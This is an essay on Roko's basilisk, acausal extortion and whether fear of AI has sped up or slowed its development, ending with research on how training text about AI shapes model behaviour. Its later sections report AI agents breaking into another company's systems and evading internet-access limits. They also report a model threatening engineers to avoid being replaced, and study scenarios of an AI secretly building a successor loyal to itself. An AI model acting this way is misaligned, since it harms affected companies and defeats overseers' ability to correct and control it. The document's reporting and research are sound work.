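Replying to Schwarz on LessWrong, a user called dxu argued that a person holding such a letter may exist only as part of the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing would keep the real person from receiving one. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He seems clearly right if the prediction is just a few notes on paper, but his confidence is harder to justify if it is a detailed simulation with experiences like his own. Roko's argument depends on such simulations, but only to carry out the punishment.

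Another of his examples resembles the AI's position. A man has to decide whether to have children, which would make his life miserable. He believes his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none and he wouldn't exist. He would rather live miserably than not at all, so FDT tells him to have children, even though he already exists and choosing differently wouldn't change that. An AI that already existed and punished Alice to make its own creation more likely would be reasoning the same way. Anyone who finds the man's reasoning absurd therefore has a reason to think a sensible AI wouldn't reason like that about Alice.

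Schwarz also points out that an agent with the right values can resist blackmail without FDT. Suppose Alice follows CDT but takes pride in refusing, and values this at 95. If she refuses and Bob punishes her, her net loss is 100 − 95 = 5, less than the 10 she would lose by paying. She would refuse even a threat she was certain Bob would carry out, as long as she valued her pride at more than 90.

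This also works for the threatener, though Schwarz doesn't apply it there. If Bob enjoys revenge and values punishing Alice at more than 1, he punishes her even though he follows CDT and can no longer get anything from her. This is the simplest way for a future AI to follow through on its threat, and it needs no controversial theory. But somebody would have to build a vengeful AI, by mistake or on purpose. That AI would also punish people whether or not its threat had ever influenced anyone, so Alice could not protect herself by being known to refuse. She would have to estimate *u* and check whether it was above 0.1.

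If the AI has no such desire for revenge, the dispute between Schwarz and the defenders of FDT matters less to Alice than it first seems. If Schwarz is right and a rational AI follows CDT, it leaves her alone. If FDT is right, she has a policy that may keep the AI from threatening her. She is most exposed if the AI follows FDT, she follows CDT, and she can read its program well enough to see a real commitment. She then gives in to the threat, but nobody can read a future AI's program that well.

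### People who cannot commit themselves to refuse

Advice to refuse the threat is easy to follow for someone who isn't frightened. Defenders of the threat say this advice comes too late for a reader who has already thought about the basilisk in detail without deciding to refuse. She can't go back and decide earlier, and she may doubt that a decision made now would hold if she became truly afraid. If the AI responds to everyone who still fears the basilisk as a group, her late decision won't remove her from that group.

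A person can't make herself immune just by announcing that she is. If she would give in 20% of the time, she is above the 1/11 threshold at which a policy of punishment becomes worthwhile for the AI. But that doesn't give the AI a reason to commit itself to punishing her. With *a* at 20%, it should still bluff unless she can detect more than 40% of bluffs, and she can't detect any. It makes no difference that she decided late to refuse, because she is no better at reading the AI's program than someone who decided early.

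*is acausal extortion possible*, another LessWrong post, tries to get around this by making the threatener simpler. The post concedes that people can't model a superintelligence, but suggests they might be able to model an alien or a human who controls one. In its example, an alien in another branch of the universe has its superintelligence simulate many possible people. The alien notices one who has thought of this scenario, and resolves to torture copies of her unless she does what it wants. She can't be sure she isn't one of the copies, so she has a reason to obey.

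A commenter replied that people know nothing about aliens, so it helps little that the alien's mind is simpler. Another pointed out that the victim has no idea what the alien wants. The author answered that this didn't matter, because one alien might want her to order chocolate ice cream and another vanilla, and she would suffer whichever she chose. Merely knowing about such threats would, in the author's view, still put her in danger.

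That answer abandons the threat, because if Alice faces the same chance of punishment whether she complies or refuses, she gains nothing by complying, and no threatener can expect to influence her. Cruel beings might still exist, but that possibility gives her no reason to obey any of them. The alien also doesn't need her help to exist. Even if it frightened her, its threat would be irrelevant to the loop unless it wanted her to build an AI.

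The human version is more troubling. Suppose a vengeful ruler is the first to control a superintelligence and punishes everyone who failed to support the project. People understand such rulers fairly well, and victorious leaders have often punished those who opposed them during their rise to power. Alice might reasonably think that *u* is above 0.1 for some particular ruler, and help out of fear. But she would be predicting what a living person will do from that person's record and promises, as people have always done with ambitious tyrants. The ruler would use the AI to carry out the punishment, and the AI's own reasoning about the past would play no part.

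*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that about once a month a new user comes to LessWrong worried about the basilisk or something like it. Other users explain why the threat fails, and the newcomer asks about an exception they haven't covered. The moderator who wrote the post suspects that many of these people are caught in a loop of anxiety that more argument makes worse. He suggests sleep, exercise, friends and, if the anxiety lasts, a therapist, but admits he doesn't know what works. He also argues that if thinking about such threats is dangerous, people should stop, and if it isn't, they are wasting their time. The advice is sensible, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who believes she has already thought too much.

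### Threats from AI systems that exist

The objection from bluffing is much weaker when there is a program to inspect. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that such extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs today, but worries that the argument will no longer apply after advanced AI arrives. Two AIs might be able to read each other's programs, which Alice can do only by assumption.

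Recent research on AI agents is mostly about this more ordinary kind of threat, in which the threatener exists and can make itself understood. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make binding commitments would help agents trust one another, but could also let them make credible threats. Some commitments may be credible only if no human can cancel them, which would give people an incentive to hand more control to their agents. An AI that has not been built cannot yet make such a commitment or show it to anyone.

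*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) is about agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. A surrogate goal is something extra that an agent cares about and its owner doesn't mind losing. The hope is that anyone who threatens the agent will target this goal, so that carrying out the threat does no real harm. In Alice's case, Bob would threaten to destroy something worthless that she had somehow come to value at 100. She might still pay him, but if she refused, her real interests would be safe. A person can't easily choose to care about something worthless, but a developer may be able to train or instruct an AI to act as if it did.

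Under the study's default instructions, an agent facing a threat ignores it if it is empty, impossible, silly or too mild, and always gives in if it is "highly effective". An agent that followed these instructions would have no reason to pay a threatener who doesn't exist and has given no sign of commitment. But if a real threatener could make his threat effective enough, his chance of being paid would be close to 1, far above the 1/11 he needs. The instructions are a starting point for an experiment and don't settle whether a rational agent ought to pay.

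An existing AI could also threaten people to get help with building a more powerful successor. Fear of one AI would then help to create another. The first AI could state its demand, show that it had punished people before, and check whether they had obeyed. But it would not have brought itself into existence, and its makers would have needed some other reason to build it.

### What a working threat would need

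For Roko's threat to work as he described it, a person today and an AI that nobody has built would have to meet several conditions between them:

| Condition | The person today | The unbuilt AI |
|---|---|---|
| She knows what it wants from her | She can guess that it wants help, but not which project to support | It cannot tell her |
| She can tell a real commitment from a bluff | She has no program to read | It has no commitment to show |
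| It would punish her after she had refused | She can't check this | It would need a theory like FDT, or a wish for revenge |
| It can find out that she refused | She may leave records | It might manage this if the records survive |
| More than 1/11 of people would pay because of the threat | She might be one of them | It can only find out afterwards |
| She thinks her risk of punishment is above 10% | A frightened person might | It can do nothing to convince her |

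The 1/11 and the 10% depend on the invented payoffs. If the punishment were 100,000 instead of 100, the 10% would fall to 0.01%, so she would be much easier to persuade. But if the cost of punishing rose in proportion, the AI would need 99% of people to pay instead of one in eleven.

No change in the payoffs would let her tell a commitment from a bluff, but a person could make that possible. Suppose a developer published the design of an AI that would punish everyone who had refused to help, and convinced people that it was the one he was going to build. They could then read the program, as Alice does. But the threat would come from the developer, who would be alive and easy to find, and they could stop him before he finished.

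## Whether fear of AI has in fact sped up its building

Roko's threat could fail as an argument and still frighten people into building AI, so whether fear has had that effect is a historical question. Several of the people who built today's most advanced AI have said publicly that it might destroy humanity, but this doesn't show that fear made them build it, let alone that nobody else would have. Showing that fear sped up AI requires the comparison that Biggs asks for, which is whether people would have built less AI, or built it later, if they had been less afraid.

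The history of a laboratory founded out of fear of AI would, on its own, read much the same whether that fear sped up AI, delayed it or made no difference. Suppose ten frightened engineers found a laboratory in 2015 and finish a powerful AI in 2035. If a company not motivated by fear would otherwise have finished the same AI in 2037, the engineers' fear brought it forward by two years. But if, without the fear, the ten would have joined that company and helped it finish in 2035, their fear made no difference to the date. And if their warnings also led to regulations that delayed everyone by three years, the AI would arrive in 2038, a year later than the company would have finished it without the fear.

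The effect of fear also depends on whether people fear that an AI will punish them, that AI will endanger everyone, or that a rival will build it first. Only fear of punishment could make Roko's threat work. In the race game, fear of a rival pushed countries towards building, while fear of the danger held them back. In practice, though, the founders of AI laboratories have given the danger as a reason to build, arguing that careful people should build it before careless ones do.

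### People who were afraid of the basilisk

Roko reported the first case himself. He wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, had worried about such punishment "to the point of having terrible nightmares". The person, who wished to remain anonymous, was presumably already involved with the future of AI, and Roko did not claim that the nightmares had changed what they did.

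Few others seem to have been so frightened. Gwern, a writer and long-standing member of LessWrong, reported that "only a few" of the forum's users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, though this was one member's impression, not a survey. Bensinger writes in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that other users promptly rejected Roko's reasoning, both as a reason to support work on AI safety and as a reason to oppose it. He knew of no documented case of anyone using the argument to raise money.

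The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary idea, because LessWrong banned the subject for about five years and someone who gave away her savings out of fear of an imaginary machine might be too embarrassed to mention it. But a donor who wanted a future AI to spare her would have had a good reason to leave a record of the gift. The frightened newcomers who still turn up on LessWrong mostly want reassurance rather than advice on where to send money.

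Even a fair number of secret donors would have made little difference. If 1,000 people had each given $1,000 out of fear, they would have raised $1 million. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it said its backers had committed $1 billion, a thousand times as much. One gifted researcher who joined a laboratory to escape punishment might have mattered more than all those donors, but nobody has identified one.

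Elon Musk's links to Roko's basilisk don't show that fear of it led him to co-found OpenAI in 2015. Roko's post mentioned him, and he knew of the basilisk by 2018, when he tweeted a pun about it ("Rococo Basilisk") that the singer Grimes had already used for a character in a music video. But the tweet was a joke, and he posted it more than two years after OpenAI was founded. The fears he has talked about in public are that AI will escape human control and that the wrong company will own it.

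Ziz LaSota is the best-documented case of someone who was really afraid of AI. Beam (2025), in *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, a New York Times report, describes how LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 hoping to "contribute to saving the world" and spent time among the rationalists, the community that had grown up around LessWrong. She later gathered a group that the press calls the Zizians, which investigators link to six deaths. Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings, and she has pleaded not guilty in a federal weapons case, according to *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, a Romanian news report (Moise, 2026).

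LaSota could not stop thinking about the basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she became convinced all the unfriendly AIs would join forces to torture her for as long as the universe lasted if she "persisted in trying to save the world". Roko's threat is almost the reverse, because his AI punishes people who do too little to bring it about. To escape the torture she feared, LaSota would only have had to stop trying to save the world, so the fear gave her no reason to build an AI. Beam reports that she never worked on AI risk, though she debated it online.

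So her fear is evidence that the idea can torment someone, but hardly that it produces AI. Her fear also fits the objection from rival AIs, since a person who takes one imaginary punisher seriously can easily come to fear another with opposite demands. It is also unclear whether the basilisk explains the violence, since Beam writes that the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from "a mix of revenge and mental health problems".

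### Founders who thought AI was dangerous

There is far more evidence of fear of AI as a danger in the history of the laboratories. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Because it was private, it is better evidence of Altman's views than a press release would be, though he was also trying to win over a rich man known to be worried about AI.

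OpenAI's public announcement that December was milder. It said that human-level AI could greatly benefit society, or greatly damage it if built or used badly, and that it would be important to have a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI's 2018 charter went further, saying that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocating safety from the outside would not be enough. OpenAI also worried that a race could leave no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first and help it instead. Time's *sam altman*, an admirer's tribute, gives a similar account of his motives, saying that AGI could do immense good but could be a weapon "in the wrong hands".

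Anthropic repeated the pattern when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it was founded because AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and might not go well. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic describes its position as "a calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

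These documents are strong evidence that fear helped create two of the leading AI companies, but weaker evidence that it helped create AI itself. Altman's "going to happen anyway" and Anthropic's "coming regardless" both mean that AI would be built with or without them. If they were right, their fear affected who built AI, how carefully, and perhaps how soon. If they were wrong, and few others would have seriously tried, their belief that AI was inevitable helped make it true. We can't tell which is the case from the founders' sincerity, because they would have written the same sentences either way.

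Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and in 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its language models. So the main technical idea didn't come from a laboratory founded out of fear of AI. But Google had working chatbots by 2021 and did not offer them to the public until 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. OpenAI's existence probably brought the public boom in AI forward, perhaps by a year or more. That would not show that the AI would never have come without OpenAI.

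Even this effect depended on decisions that had little to do with fear. The programmer Simon Willison notes on his blog that, according to a 2023 Forbes report, OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. He also quotes an email Altman sent to OpenAI's board two months before the release, saying that something the company was doing or planning "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to find funding. A safety-minded founder who feared careless competitors might write that, but so might any businessman. If the tactic worked, it also slowed those competitors down, so one cannot simply add OpenAI's work to what everyone else would have done without it.

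Fear of AI's dangers also led Anthropic to delay releasing Claude by about a year. In a 2023 statement, the company said it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the field. It began offering Claude to customers once other companies' releases had narrowed the gap and further delay seemed pointless.

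### Yudkowsky's part

The most direct claim that a warning about AI sped it up comes from Altman. In February 2023, he tweeted that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

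*Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) notes that Altman's tweet can be read as trolling, since Yudkowsky had by then lost nearly all hope that humanity would handle AI responsibly. Yudkowsky has said that he cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created. Still, part of the tweet's claim can be checked. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Yudkowsky also spent years persuading clever young people that AGI was possible and that nothing mattered more.

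Altman's remark supports a narrower claim than the loop. Yudkowsky taught his readers both that AGI was coming and that it would probably be deadly. A reader who believed the first claim but wasn't worried by the second would have had an excellent reason to start an AI company. Altman credits him with getting people "interested", and people can be interested in something without fearing it. If they were motivated by the expectation of AGI rather than fear of it, then step 1 of the loop helped bring about step 4 without much contribution from steps 2 and 3.

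A few of the people who feared AI have suspected that they also sped it up. Beam reports that around 2019 there was a sense among the rationalists that, by encouraging so many talented people to work on AI, they had hastened what they wanted to stop. This route is more plausible than Roko's. A student reads that AI may kill everyone, learns machine learning to make it safe, and ends up at a company where the same skills make the models more capable. Whether this has sped up AI overall depends on how many of those students would have gone into machine learning anyway, since the field was also becoming very well paid, and nobody seems to have counted them.

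### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is a better test, because it is over and historians have access to both sides' records. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had thought. They argued that no shelter would protect against such a bomb, and that the only reply to a German one would be the threat of another.

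The fear of a German bomb was reasonable but mistaken. In 1942, while the Americans were turning their research into an enormous industrial programme, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the work. German physicists went on with small experiments and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made. The United States tested its own bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

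In Merton's terms, "Germany will soon have the bomb" was a false belief that stayed false. The prediction "somebody will soon have the bomb" did come true, because the people who feared a German bomb built their own. Anyone who says that fear of a rival's AI is self-fulfilling should therefore specify which prediction they mean, because an American laboratory could build a powerful AI out of fear of a Chinese one that never arrives.

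The effect of fear is also much clearer for the atomic bomb than for the AI companies. The American government's first grant for uranium research, made soon after Einstein's letter, was $6,000. The government eventually spent about $2 billion on the bomb. No company would have paid that much for a weapon, and it is hard to imagine Congress doing so in peacetime for a device that many physicists doubted would work. Without the fear of Germany, somebody would probably have built an atomic bomb at some point, but almost certainly not by 1945. AI companies, by contrast, expect to make a great deal of money from AI, so they would still have a strong motive to build it without the fear.

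The project also continued after the fear that started it had gone. By the end of 1944 its leaders knew there was no German bomb to worry about. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned this, apparently the only scientist there to leave for that reason. By then the factories were running, the war with Japan was continuing, and thousands of people wanted to finish the work. So fear may be needed to start a programme but not to keep it going, and later reassurance about the rival may not stop it.

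One part of the story does come close to a self-fulfilling fear of a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Spies supplied much better evidence, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The Americans had set out to avoid facing an enemy with an atomic bomb, and their success gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build one.

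### Fear as a brake

Many of the people who feared AI most in 2026 called for restraint, which suggests that fear does not only speed up its building. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, for companies to coordinate on how fast they move, and for countries to cooperate. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators whatever others did. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

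A letter and an essay do not themselves delay any work, and a company that is ahead may like the idea of everyone slowing down. OpenAI, however, has paused some of its own training. In July some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

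The paused training runs are in one respect better evidence than anything in the founding documents. To know what OpenAI's founders would have done without their fear, we would have to imagine how a decade might have gone differently. But the training runs were already scheduled when OpenAI delayed them and gave the danger as its reason. The company may have had other motives, such as avoiding lawsuits or not wanting to sell a product that ignores instructions, but the immediate effect on its own work is hard to dispute.

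The effect on AI as a whole is much less certain. If OpenAI's founding brought advanced AI forward by a year, cancelling that out would take 26 two-week pauses, and its competitors would have to pause too. The summer's pauses also followed real incidents, so people were responding to what existing systems had done rather than to fear of an AI that nobody has built. The prophecies may still have mattered, because managers who had spent years reading about AI escaping human control were perhaps more willing to stop when it happened on a small scale.

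President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Refusing to slow AI down is not the same as speeding it up, so this would count as fear speeding up AI only if he would have accepted limits had he been less worried about China. His administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race", which could be cited as evidence that fear of a rival drove his refusal, but he might well have refused limits for the sake of economic growth, or simply because he dislikes regulation.

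Fear of AI has thus been a reason both to build it and to slow down, sometimes for the same person. Because he thought AI was dangerous, Amodei helped found a company that builds powerful AI, and five years later he gave the same danger as a reason to slow down. These positions are consistent if he sees the companies as caught in a trust dilemma, since he would then ask for an agreement as soon as he thought he might get one.

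### Whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous

Researchers can test one claim in this area by experiment, because they can train language models repeatedly under different conditions. A language model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text is about evil or deceitful AI. If the model later has to act as "an AI assistant", those descriptions may shape how it behaves. The researcher Alex Turner has called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a model acts against what its developers or users intended.

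Anthropic believes that something like this happened to one of its own models. In tests before its 2025 release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when it learned that they might replace it. In May 2026, the company traced this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company's researchers blamed science fiction in particular. Anthropic said it had since changed its training and that later models "never" blackmailed anyone in these tests.

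The explanation may be right, but the success of the new training doesn't show that it is. Teaching a child not to hit his brother can work whether he learned to hit from television or figured it out himself. Similarly, a model that has a task to finish and evidence that it is about to be replaced might resort to blackmail simply because blackmail would work. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing models that differ only in the text about AI in their training data.

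Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe the first controlled study of this kind in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained the first model on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text after a filter had removed about 9% of the documents to take out most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% specially written documents, including news stories, research papers and film plots. One model's documents showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed AIs behaving well in the same situations.

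The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, for example, the model has to design its own successor, and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no documents had been written to match them. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

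| What the model read about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The text a model is given about AI clearly affects its answers, but the evidence that frightening stories do harm is weaker than the evidence that encouraging ones do good. Adding stories of misbehaviour raised the rate by only six points on the questions they were written for, and not at all on the others. The worst result in the table is about the 50% that a model would score by answering at random.

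The filtered model is better evidence of harm, since removing discussion of AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions. But the filter also removed much discussion of AI that wasn't frightening, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from removing stories about evil machines.

Companies train their models further before releasing them, to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained earlier on text about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned action much less often than the model trained on ordinary text (9% of the time, against 34%). The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour also behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. When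 they instead added the same kind of stories near the end of the first stage of training, the harm persisted.

These are small models by the standards of 2026, and the study measured their choices in one-step questions with two answers, not their behavior when given tools and a long task. Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers trained each only once. Some of the smaller differences, such as the six points, could be variation between runs on the same text, but the difference between 45% and 9% is too large to dismiss in this way. The further training was also simpler than what the large companies use, and nobody knows whether the difference would be as large in a model that can plan an attack on another company's computers.

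Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of dangerous AI, so the results don't support the conclusion that people should stop writing about it. Many of the helpful documents also described the danger. In them, an AI considered a harmful action, the text explained why it was tempting, and the AI decided against it. Writers who want to help could keep describing how AI might go wrong, as long as enough other text shows it behaving well.

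If frightening stories do make AI behave worse, they are a self-fulfilling prophecy about how an AI behaves. That effect doesn't explain why the AI was built, because its developers had decided to build it before training it on those stories. OpenAI paused its training in 2026 because its agents had misbehaved, so a prophecy that made AI more dangerous might even lead people to build less of it.
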